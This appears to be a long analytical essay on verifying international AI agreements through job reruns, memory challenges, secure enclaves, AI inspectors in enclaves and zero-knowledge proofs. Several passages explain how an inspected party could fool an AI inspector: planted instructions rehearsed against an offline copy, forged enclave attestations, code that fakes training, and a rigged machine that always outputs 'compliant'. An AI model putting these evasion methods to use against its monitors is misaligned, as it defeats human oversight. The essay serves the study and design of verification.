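Karvonen and colleagues also identify a weakness in a related check that compares the model's internal numbers instead of its choice of tokens. A cheat could write any text, feed it through the model and record the internal numbers. A rerun would then match them perfectly, because the check shows that the model processed the text, not that it wrote the text. The inspecting party therefore has to repeat the choice of tokens as well.

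### Programs written to pass a rerun

In the example, the state uses an approved model, and the parties could also agree on the software that runs it. Training is different because the state writes the program. An inspecting party can ask for copies of the model saved at intervals, pick two consecutive ones at random, and repeat the training between them. But the program might not do any real training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describes code that overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the "training data". A rerun would reproduce the declared result because it would copy in the same finished weights.

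The RAND paper lists the detection of such code and data among the main open problems. It collects a number of possible constraints:

- The training data must come in a random order that the state didn't choose.
- The model should remember best what it saw most recently, as models in honest training do.
- The code must have the normal structure of a training program.
- The state must account for its total computing, which limits how much it can spend on preparing a fake.

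Each constraint rules out some tricks, but nobody knows which combination would be enough. Detecting the tricks is at least easier than finding every backdoor in a program, because the inspecting party only needs to catch those that operate during the runs it examines.

One proposed test is to have a capable AI model read the code and data for signs of deceit. The rerun was supposed to give the AI inspector reliable evidence. For training, though, an AI inspector may first have to judge whether the rerun is genuine, and the state can try to fool that inspector too.

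### Work that nobody declared

The RAND paper separates declared computing from undeclared computing. For declared work, the inspecting party must check whether the declaration is true and whether the work is allowed. For undeclared work, it must look for hidden jobs in known data centres and for unreported data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever of these four checks is weakest.

Reruns check for false declarations, and the AI inspector judges whether the declared work is allowed. To find hidden jobs in known data centres, the inspecting party can add *memory challenges*, in which it fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces within a time limit. If the data fill the memory, there is no room for a hidden model.

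Timing shows whether the machine is keeping the data somewhere else. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's working paper, a server reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. The challenge interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it includes the disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

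Power sensors are less disruptive. The inspecting party uses their readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and checks whether the declared jobs account for it. The estimate is rough, because AI chips may deliver from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of peak performance, depending on the work and how well the operator organises it. A state could declare slow, wasteful jobs, run them efficiently and use the time saved for something else. The RAND paper therefore describes sensors and other external devices as most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

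None of this would reveal a secret data centre. When a commenter made this point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, Cankaya agreed and called it a very important problem outside the paper's scope. Inspectors in Iraq faced the same problem in 1991.

The RAND paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks by itself.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
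|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions inside AI chips that record what ran | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that copy data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with reruns | Unsolved technical problems and wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
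| Interviews | Contradictions in what employees tell inspectors | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for other countries to confirm |

According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research has advanced considerably. The other three layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

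The layers are also less independent for job 412,007 than for a hidden data centre, because chip features, taps and reruns all pass on the same misleading text. But an employee who knows what the posts were for can report the violation no matter how the official worded the request.

### Can a body of records be too large to fake?

Another argument for AI inspectors relies on the volume of evidence. A data centre's work produces requests, answers, program versions, emails, invoices, staff rotas and power readings, which all have to be consistent with each other. Someone who falsifies one record must also change every record connected with it. An AI inspector can compare far more records than a team of people could, so perhaps not even a state could invent a false history free of contradictions.

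Suppose a forgery creates 5,000 places where two records might contradict each other, and the forger gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 5,000 right is less than 1 percent.

People forging records by hand would struggle to keep them consistent. But a language model can write thousands of emails and reports from a single cover story, and software can find and correct the contradictions before anyone inspects them. A state with a copy of the inspector could use it to check the forgeries too. The error rate then falls towards zero for every comparison the state can make itself, so agreement among documents written by the same party is weak evidence that they are genuine.

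The official behind job 412,007 may not need to forge anything. If the operation runs as a market research project from its first day, its budget, emails and requests will all fit that story, as they would in a real project.

Consistency is stronger evidence when a record takes a lot of computation to produce. A state that invents a large, innocent training run to explain its chips' activity has to provide intermediate results that a rerun can reproduce. If the constraints on fake training hold, the state can only get those results by doing the training, and the chips it uses for that can't do the forbidden work at the same time.

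Records held by outsiders are also harder to falsify. They help less if a government is working with all its domestic companies, as in Cankaya's worst case, because those companies' records would then count as the state's own.

People are another independent source of evidence. According to the RAND paper, interviewees who agree to lie may struggle to do so convincingly, and forging financial documents is harder when employees can report it. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. But if a state had AI write the false records, fewer people would need to know about them, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

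Honest records also contradict each other, because clocks drift, machines fail, and people enter the wrong project code. The parties would have to allow some mismatches, so a forger could make a few mistakes without exceeding the limit.

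## What can secure enclaves guarantee?

Even after the parties have fixed the records, the inspecting party depends on a computer it can't watch, because the inspected state will want the AI inspector to run on its own territory. If the state secretly replaced the agreed model with a program that always prints "compliant", the network taps, sampling and reruns would achieve nothing. A secure enclave should expose such a swap, because it can report which program it is running.

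### How an enclave identifies its program

Technical papers call enclaves trusted execution environments, or TEEs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists three main properties. The first is isolation, which means that software outside the enclave, even the machine's operating system, can't read or change what is inside. The second is protected memory. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so the chips hold only scrambled data.

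The third is attestation, which takes four steps:

1. The inspecting party sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program that the enclave has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a secret key stored in the hardware.
4. The inspecting party checks the signature against the chipmaker's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.

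In symbols, the attestation is

σ = Sign(fingerprint of the program, random number).

The random number prevents the state from saving an attestation made while it was complying and presenting it later. If the agreed program also fingerprints the model's weights and blocks every output except "compliant" and "violation", one signature can cover the program, the weights and the output restriction.

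The signature is convincing only to someone who trusts the company that made the chip. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclaves on AMD's server processors, users have to trust AMD, its firmware and some standard cryptography. That is usually acceptable to a company renting computers from a cloud provider, but a government may be less willing to rely on a chip designed in a rival country.

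### A model in place of a neutral person

Two parties who won't show each other their data can hire a neutral person to look at both sets. They can also use cryptography that computes a joint result without revealing the inputs, but this requires an exact formula and is very slow for language models. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce one token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

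*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, January 2025) proposed that a capable AI model could take the neutral person's place. The parties would agree on the model, its prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model would run in an environment that keeps no memory of earlier data, controls where information can go, and lets both sides check that the agreed model and prompt are in use.

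One of their examples resembles an AI inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords without encryption, and the company doesn't want to reveal its business secrets. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Nobody can fully prove that the model's answer is right, partly because a question in ordinary language doesn't define an exact function. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task that does have an exact answer, which was to say whether any two connected points shared a colour in a network coloured with three colours. Across a thousand random networks, it was right only 35 percent of the time and recognised 14 percent of the correct colourings.

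In the test, the model was better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly. Today's models are far more capable, but an AI inspector could still leave sums and exact comparisons to ordinary code and use its own judgement only for semantic questions.

The proposal also has a serious drawback for treaties. Shumailov and colleagues explain that full attestation in practice requires an open model, whose weights both sides can examine. They warn that adversaries can then efficiently build adversarial inputs offline. The access that gives the parties confidence in the AI inspector would therefore also make it easier to practice deceiving it.

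In September 2026, Duddu and He published what they describe as the first implementation of the idea. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, both with their enclave functions switched on. The system signs separate statements about which model ran, which input it received and which output it gave. In a treaty inspection, the inspecting party could compare the input's fingerprint with the one from the network tap to confirm that the AI inspector received the same record that crossed the cable.

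Producing these statements added less than 0.2 percent to the running time. In earlier benchmarks, the enclave itself slowed computation by less than 7 percent, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to reject enclaves.

Duddu and He's security tests measured whether someone could extract private details from the model with cleverly worded questions. In a reading task, two of the three unprotected models leaked such details every time. Extra training, together with a second model that checked and rewrote the answers, reduced the rate to between 1 and 3 percent for all three. This protection matters much less for an inspector that can answer only "compliant" or "violation". The greater danger for a treaty is evidence designed to distort the answer, which these tests did not cover.

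### Forty questions and four answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the published design that most resembles an AI inspector. The system has three AI agents: one for the inspected party, one for the inspecting party, and an inspector that runs in an enclave between them.

The inspected party's agent starts the inspector and sets limits on the audit. It then computes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list. The inspecting party's agent takes a broad question, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes, and breaks it into narrow ones. It sends these to the inspector one at a time and chooses each after seeing the previous answer.

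To answer, the inspector can list, search or read files. It requests each file from the inspected party's agent and checks it against the signed list, so the inspected party can't swap a file during the audit. The inspector then replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks any other reply, and the inspecting party never sees an explanation.

The four possible replies limit how much the inspecting party can learn. A choice among four carries two bits, so with a budget of 40 questions the most that can leak is

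40 × log₂ 4 = 40 × 2 = 80 bits.

Without a limit on how many bits the answers can reveal, a hostile inspecting party could extract a secret key by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. A limit of 80 bits per session is too low to reveal a full 256-bit key in one session, but four sessions could leak 320 bits. A treaty with monthly inspections would need a limit for the whole year, or a right to refuse questions. Rowstron suggests a similar safeguard as an extension, with both sides approving each question before the inspector answers it.

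Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers whose code was publicly available, treating the code as secret. Two of the five broad questions were about the paper: whether the code implements what it describes, and whether there is good evidence that the code produced its results. With the right paper, the system answered "yes" to 37 of these 42 questions. Rowstron checked the other five answers, and they seemed correct. For example, one repository lacked the changes to Linux that its paper described, and another was little more than a skeleton.

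In each case, Rowstron then gave the system a paper chosen at random from the other 20. It answered "no" to all 42 questions. It had also caught a real discrepancy in Rowstron's own project, when a draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions that nobody had coded yet.

The other three questions were more subjective, and their answers were less stable. They were whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether it implemented its cryptography correctly. None of them depends on the paper, but switching papers changed 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent). Rowstron reports under 20 percent, which fits only if the total includes the questions about the paper. He thinks the answers that changed were borderline cases. A treaty's semantic questions could produce many such cases, and a state would not accept a sanction based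 on a verdict that a second run might have reversed.

As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool full access to the code. The tool's findings matched every answer about the papers but contradicted 11 of the others. In one case, the audit had reported insecure home-made cryptography but the tool found none, so the report may have been a false alarm. But the tool and the inspector both used Google's Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes.

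With the right paper, the audits took between 20 and 85 minutes. Seven of the 21 needed more than 40 questions, and one needed 54. An inspecting party that wanted to complete a 54-question audit in one session would have to accept a leakage limit of 108 bits or ask fewer questions.

These results come from an easier setting than a treaty inspection. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave, so the experiment emulated both the enclave and its attestation. The language model ran remotely as an ordinary commercial service, so the code under audit left the premises. A company might accept that under a confidentiality contract, but a state guarding its secrets from a rival would not.

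No one tried to fool the inspector either. Some repositories were paired with the wrong paper, but they were honest repositories whose programmers had no reason to disguise them. Rowstron did include a hostile inspected party in a mathematical model of the protocol, and allowed it to show two versions of a file or reuse old signatures. In this model, such a party can't get a favourable verdict while keeping a planted instruction out of the record. The model doesn't cover whether the instruction would fool the inspector.

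### A signed record that nobody may open

Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep out planted instructions, because the inspector has to read the files to judge them. Removing everything that might be an instruction would also remove material the inspector needs.

The reply to this problem is that the attempt leaves evidence. After each request, both sides add the request and the response to a running fingerprint:

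Hᵢ = fingerprint of (Hᵢ₋₁, request i, response i).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can later remove a file from the history without changing the final value. The inspected party must sign that value to receive its verdict. If it fools the inspector, its signature also covers the file that did so, which Rowstron describes as a constant threat of exposure for the cheat.

The threat works only if somebody can open the record. The system encrypts the detailed log, which includes the inspector's reasoning, with the inspected party's key, so the inspecting party receives a copy it can't read. A court could order a company to decrypt the log, and Rowstron has such cases in mind, along with contracts that punish cheating. But a state that has just received a "compliant" verdict has no reason to hand over the key, and no court can readily force it to.

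Under Cankaya's condition for deterring a covert cheat, the consequences of being caught matter only if the probability of detection is above zero. Suppose an agreement required opening one of each year's twelve monthly logs, chosen at random. If a state planted an instruction in a single month, there would be a one-in-twelve chance that the opened log contained it. If the state planted one every month, the opened log would always contain one. The agreement would also have to treat a lost key as a violation.

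Opening a log exposes the secrets that the AI inspector was supposed to protect, so the parties could do it only rarely or in front of a very small group. Opening it also helps only if the people reading the log recognise the deception. They would easily spot a comment telling the inspector to ignore errors, but a well-disguised propaganda job may fool them as well as the inspector.

Rowstron also suggests asking the inspector whether the files contain any planted instructions. That could catch a careless cheat, but a state with a copy of the inspector would include the question when it tested its files beforehand.

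### The auditor in a box

The open-source auditor in a box, released in 2026, runs an open language model in a real enclave. The two parties write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, each step of the computation and the outputs. They send their encrypted data to the enclave, which carries out only that plan. In Rowstron's system, the inspector instead decides which files to look at. A fixed plan is easier for both sides to examine beforehand, but an inspector that chooses its own files may find something nobody thought to put in a plan.

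Its developers assume that each party will try to exploit the model but doesn't want to be caught. They also assume that each party can test an identical copy of the model offline as often as it likes, and they accept that a party could use these tests to find a planted instruction it was confident would work. Rowstron's experiments left out this kind of rehearsal.

The design also assumes that the enclave and its attestation are sound and that the model classifies ordinary inputs faithfully. Neither assumption covers the out-of-the-ordinary inputs an adversary would supply. The developers propose detectors for planted instructions, appeals for parties wrongly accused, and legal action against guilty parties. Legal action is a plausible answer for two companies, but for an agreement between the United States and China, the developers say the parties might need to think much more carefully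 about weaknesses in the hardware and software.

### When the inspected state owns the machine

Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider use enclaves to protect their data from the provider's software, but they still rely on the provider to keep intruders away from the hardware. The AMD introduction explicitly describes this division of trust. In a treaty inspection, however, the party that controls the hardware may be the one cheating.

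In 2025, several research teams showed how much that trust matters. A group at KU Leuven, working with the University of Birmingham, built a device for less than 50 euros that extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers. Their attack, Battering RAM, works against Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Intel (2025) replied that this attack and a similar one, WireTap, assume direct physical access to the hardware.

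*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer servers using equipment that costs under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The researchers obtained the secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with trusted status, which let them sign false attestations on any computer. They also ran AI work without enclave protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. They said they could also return incorrect output under a seemingly valid attestation (The Hacker News, 2025).

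*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attack also requires control of the operating system. That would be an obstacle for an outside attacker, but a state that owns the computer already has that control.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same location always produce the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize when data repeat. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the result every time, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that processor makers gave up this variation to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, so a full repair requires new hardware.

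The usual remedy is to check where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* notes that enclaves in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and some services now accept an enclave only if it can show it is in one. This helps only if the guards are independent of the inspected state.

Other attacks don't need physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software-only attack that can read and change the protected memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors. Academic teams developed all these attacks, and a state could spend far more looking for similar flaws.

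In an inspection, forged attestations are a more serious problem than stolen data. The files in the enclave belong to the inspected state, so it gains little by reading them, although it might discover the inspecting party's questions or the weights of a model it was not supposed to see. With a forged attestation, the state could run a program that always answers "compliant" and present the result as the agreed model's verdict. Moving the machine to the inspecting party's territory would instead give that party the chance to break into the enclave and read the state's secrets.

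Enclaves may still be useful as one layer among several. The parties could buy processors at random, record their identities, and keep them in a room that both sides guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against states, and it discusses enclosures that destroy a chip if someone tampers with it. But if both sides guard the room well enough to prevent tampering, much of the inspecting party's confidence comes from the guards and seals, and it needs the enclave less.

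### Two computers that must agree

In Cankaya's design, the inspected state and the inspecting party each bring their own computers to a sealed room, so neither has to trust the other's hardware. Suppose a computer from each side receives the same 3,000 records. Both computers check the fingerprints and run the same model with the same settings. Each passes its answer to a simple device, which releases a verdict only if the answers match.

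If the state has rigged its own computer to output "compliant", the inspecting party's computer will still output "violation" whenever the agreed model does, and the device that compares the two outputs won't release a "compliant" verdict. If the inspecting party has rigged its computer to send out stolen secrets, the state's computer won't produce the same message, so the device will block it. To release a false verdict, a cheat would have to corrupt both computers or the device. The device only compares two words, so it can be simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine.

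The inspecting party's computer will have read the state's secrets, so the inspectors can't take it back afterwards. The state would have to keep it in the room or destroy its memory. Like the gateway, the room would need physical monitoring for hidden signals.

A disagreement also reveals information, because it adds a third possible outcome to "compliant" and "violation". A monthly inspection can then leak up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. That is about 19 bits a year, compared with 12 for two outcomes, which is still very little.

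A more serious difficulty is that the state can turn every detection into a disagreement and blame a faulty machine, so the agreement needs a way to settle disputes. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the parties can run the same records again on fresh computers and see which of the original answers was wrong. Exact repeatability requires both sides to fix the random numbers and the order of addition, as in the reruns of recorded jobs.

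The two sides could also use chips from different countries, so that neither depends on a manufacturer in the other's territory. It is then harder to make the chips' results match exactly. Cankaya's program that imitates Nvidia chips might solve this, but it would make inspections slower.

### A faithful run and a correct verdict

Suppose the hardware works perfectly and the sample includes job 412,007, the election propaganda that an official worded as market research. If that wording fools the agreed model, the enclave will correctly attest that the model processed the genuine record and output "compliant". Both computers in the sealed room will give the same output, because any machine that runs the model correctly will reproduce its mistake.

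In the notation of the adversary's task, enclaves and matched computers can establish that

y = A(x),

where y is the verdict, A the agreed inspector and x the record. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same equation without trusted hardware. The equation leaves open whether y is true.

The parties can check a short program that adds up chip-hours and compares the total with a limit by reading its code. Once they agree that the program is correct, proof that it ran is also proof that the sum is right. They can't do this with a language model, because nobody can read its weights and find the records it will misjudge. An enclave around Gemini 1.5 Flash would have signed every answer in the colouring test, including the 65 percent that were wrong.

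## Can zero-knowledge proofs replace the inspector's judgement?

Enclaves and matched computers can show that the agreed model produced a verdict, as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show the same thing without requiring trust in the inspected state's hardware. The state runs the AI inspector on its own machines and hands over the verdict with a proof that the model produced it. The inspecting party checks the proof on its own computer, without seeing the state's files.

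### A small proof, step by step

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, explain the idea with an exchange about square roots. In a slightly simpler version, a state claims that 15 has a square root modulo 77, meaning a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77. The state knows one such number, 13 (13 × 13 = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15), and wants to keep it secret.

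1. The state picks a random number, say 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23. The state multiplies 23 by 15 to get 345, which leaves 37, and sends both 23 and 37.
2. The inspecting party checks that 23 × 15 leaves 37 and that 23 shares no factor with 77. It then tosses a coin to choose one of the two numbers and asks for its square root.
3. If the coin picks 23, the state reveals 10. If it picks 37, the state reveals 10 × 13 = 130, which leaves 53.
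4. The inspecting party squares the answer and checks the remainder. For 53, the square is 2,809, which does leave 37.

The two sides repeat this with a new random number each time. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 13 by trial and error. If the state replaces 77 with the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can find the root in a practical amount of time.

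*Completeness* means an honest party with a true claim can always convince the checker. Here, a state that knows the root can answer either question.

*Soundness* means that a party with a false claim will almost certainly fail. If 15 had no square root, 23 and 37 could not both have one, because dividing one root by the other would give a root of 15. At least one of the two questions would then have no correct answer, and the coin flip would select an unanswerable question at least half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

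*Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns only that the claim is true. In each round, the inspecting party sees one random number and its square. It could have written the same record without the state's help by choosing 53 first, squaring it to get 37, and dividing 37 by 15 to get 23. It therefore can't learn anything about 13 from the record.

### A guarantee against every strategy

Soundness covers every strategy a cheat might try, including strategies nobody has thought of. The standard definition of an interactive proof even allows the cheat unlimited computing power (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). Practical systems for AI usually offer a slightly weaker guarantee. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness against every *efficient* cheat, and its system could fail if someone found a fast way to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

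A trained classifier has no guarantee of either kind. In the notation of the adversary's task, a sound inspector would satisfy

Pr[A(x) = "compliant"] ≤ ε for every x in E(v),

where v is any violation and ε is tiny. Good test results don't establish this, because the inspected party needs only one x that works. Putting a language model in the checker's place in an interactive proof doesn't supply the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that such a checker may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of its competence.

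Rehearsal also doesn't help a state cheat in the square-root protocol. A state could practise for years against a perfect copy of the checker and would still fail half the rounds on a false claim, because the checker tosses the coin after the state has sent its two numbers.

Many practical proofs have no live exchange, so a cheat can rehearse again. These proofs choose each question with a fingerprint of the prover's own messages instead of a coin toss, and a cheat can keep changing the messages in private until the fingerprint produces an easy question. Designers count these attempts when they calculate a cheat's chance of success. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows a cheat 2⁶⁴ tries and still keeps the total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a language model that reads logs.

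### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Physicists have applied zero-knowledge methods to arms control for more than a decade. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a way to show that two warheads are identical without measuring anything secret about either. The three researchers developed the method further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

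Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains zero-knowledge proofs with two cups that the host claims contain the same secret number of marbles, N. While the inspector is away, the host puts 100 − N marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector then chooses which cup to pour into which bucket and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the cups match, both buckets contain 100 marbles, a number the inspector already knew, so the count reveals nothing about N. If the cups differ, the host could prepare a different bucket for each, but the inspector has an even chance of pairing them the wrong way round. A host who cheats in five rounds has about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection.

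In the real scheme, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam passes through the warhead, and dense parts block more of it, so an array of detectors behind it would normally record a picture of the design. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The bubbles record the count without electronics, so neither side has to search a chip for hidden functions, as it would with an electronic information barrier.

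Before the inspection, the host exposes each detector to just enough neutrons to fill in what the genuine warhead will block. If N_ref is the count expected behind a genuine warhead and N_max the count with nothing in the way, the host preloads N_max − N_ref bubbles. An inspected item then adds N_item, and the total is

N_max − N_ref + N_item,

which equals N_max at every position if the item matches. The picture is flat.

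Random variation in the neutron counts does not reveal the design. Larger counts fluctuate more, but the preload fluctuates too, and the two together vary exactly as any count with an average of N_max would, however much the warhead blocks. The inspector could therefore have predicted both the average and the noise.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this on hidden patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using a row of seven detectors. The matching pattern gave a flat result, and three altered patterns stood out clearly. The result was less clear for a fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because a genuine item would look at least that uneven about 1.3 percent of the time. More neutrons or repeated tests would settle such a case.

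They also calculated the odds for a host who presents ten items, of which only the reference is genuine, with nine preloads made to suit the fakes. The inspector assigns the preloads at random, so the one genuine preload has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the one genuine item. If a mismatch slips through a tenth of the time, the host escapes with a probability of at most

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 0.19.

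Further rounds reduce this. A failed test also exposes part of the host's secret, because the picture is no longer flat. This deters cheating but also punishes honest mistakes. Marleau and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that a slightly misaligned warhead would show its edges, and that if the beam never came on, the inspector would see the whole preload.

Later experiments have come closer to testing real weapons. At MIT, Vavrek (2017) hid the design behind a foil whose composition the inspector does not know, and could still tell stand-ins for genuine warheads from fakes (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used highly enriched uranium as the reference and depleted uranium as the fake (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information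 Barrier*). Their circuit of about 500 simple parts, each large enough to X-ray, measured a difference between the two that chance would produce about one time in a billion. They have yet to test it on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, and they note that no state has tried to confirm that warheads were dismantled under an agreement with another state.

### The genuine warhead in the room

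A match shows only that the items are alike. Marleau and colleagues observed that even if every item the host presented were identical, they might all be equivalent to "an empty container". For a match to show that the items are real warheads, at least one must be real, and the inspector needs some other reason to believe that it is.

The usual suggestion is to take the reference warhead from a missile that the inspector picks at random from those on duty. A state would be taking a great risk if it armed its missiles with fakes to deceive an inspector. Inspectors would then have to guard the reference between visits. The mathematics extends trust from the reference to many other warheads, but trust in the reference itself depends on the military risk of deploying fakes and on secure storage.

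To avoid needing a reference, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy trained a neural network on simulated neutron readings to recognise whether an object contains enough weapons-grade uranium (*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*). Unlike a comparison with a single reference, the network works for warheads of different designs. But the scheme replaces a comparison that has known odds with a trained classifier. The simulated fakes had missing uranium, less enriched uranium, or lead in place of uranium. A state would instead search for an object that this particular network misjudges, so the warhead scheme would have the same weakness as the AI inspector.

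### What a proof about an AI model says

For an AI inspector, the proof must show that the model matching one commitment, given the record matching another, outputs "compliant". The proof can hide both the weights and the record.

Such proofs are possible because a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. To check whether C is the product of two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the checker can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and test whether

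A(Br) = Cr.

Checking C this way takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product in the ordinary way, and a wrong C almost never passes. Proof systems for AI use a related method called sumcheck. For steps that are not multiplications, they look up the results in agreed tables.

Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. By that measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second. Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it ran on a faster chip, but it does not yet hide the data. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the data and takes 0.56 trillionths, counting only the parameters the model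 uses on each token.

These proving times look manageable for the monthly sample of 3,000 records. Suppose each record has 2,048 tokens and the inspector answers with one word, so it needs only one pass per record. zkLLM would have needed about 28 days on a single chip to generate the proofs for a 13-billion-parameter inspector. At FlashProve's rate, the same work would take about 12 hours, or four days for an inspector that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The proofs would take longer if the inspector reasoned at length before answering, but a state could use more than one chip.

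Proving all million jobs would be far harder. Song notes that FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a fast commercial system takes to read the same input. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while commercial systems use rounded decimals. On long texts the two versions can produce different results, which leaves an honest operator without a valid proof. For the AI inspector, the parties can avoid this problem by agreeing that the whole-number version is the official one.

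Song's own system checks random parts of the computation as it actually ran. At its default settings, an operator could skip just under half the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the defaults to catch companies that quietly substitute a cheaper model, and a treaty would need stricter settings. Exactly rerunning a small sample of the data centre's ordinary jobs seems a better way to check them.

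### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove because it repeats a more complicated computation many times. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. Proving a million such steps one after another would take 28 years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger.

Their own system avoids the problem by proving a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets. Liang and colleagues estimate, by adding up measurements of the separate parts, that proving would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and an untriggered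 backdoor would not affect the score.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving only randomly chosen training steps. The developer commits to intermediate results during training, an outside device fingerprints the traffic between machines, and the auditor later picks which steps the developer must prove. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate was that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They have not built the system and expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 open problems, and the design does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts models or the reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on.

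### A rule that fits in a formula

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the figure the European Union uses to single out the most powerful general-purpose models. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so the rule for a model with P parameters and D tokens is

6 × P × D ≤ 10²⁵.

A state that trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations. It can commit to the parameter and token counts and prove that they satisfy the inequality without revealing either count to its rival. If it had used 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and it could not produce a valid proof from the true numbers.

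The state could instead commit to false numbers, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tie the commitments to the training steps and the network traffic. It could also describe one run as two, so the agreement has to define where a run begins and ends. These problems are difficult, but neither requires anyone to judge what a text means. Counting rules for nuclear weapons are similar, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that checks committed warhead declarations in this way.

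But such rules may be too coarse. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals reveal little about whether a state runs only approved models or uses them for forbidden purposes.

### A rule that doesn't

Suppose the agreement forbids research towards AI systems that improve themselves without human help. A laboratory has a program that proposes changes to other programs, tests them and keeps the best. The laboratory might be using it to speed up weather forecasts or to work towards the banned goal. For the first few months, the code could be the same in either case.

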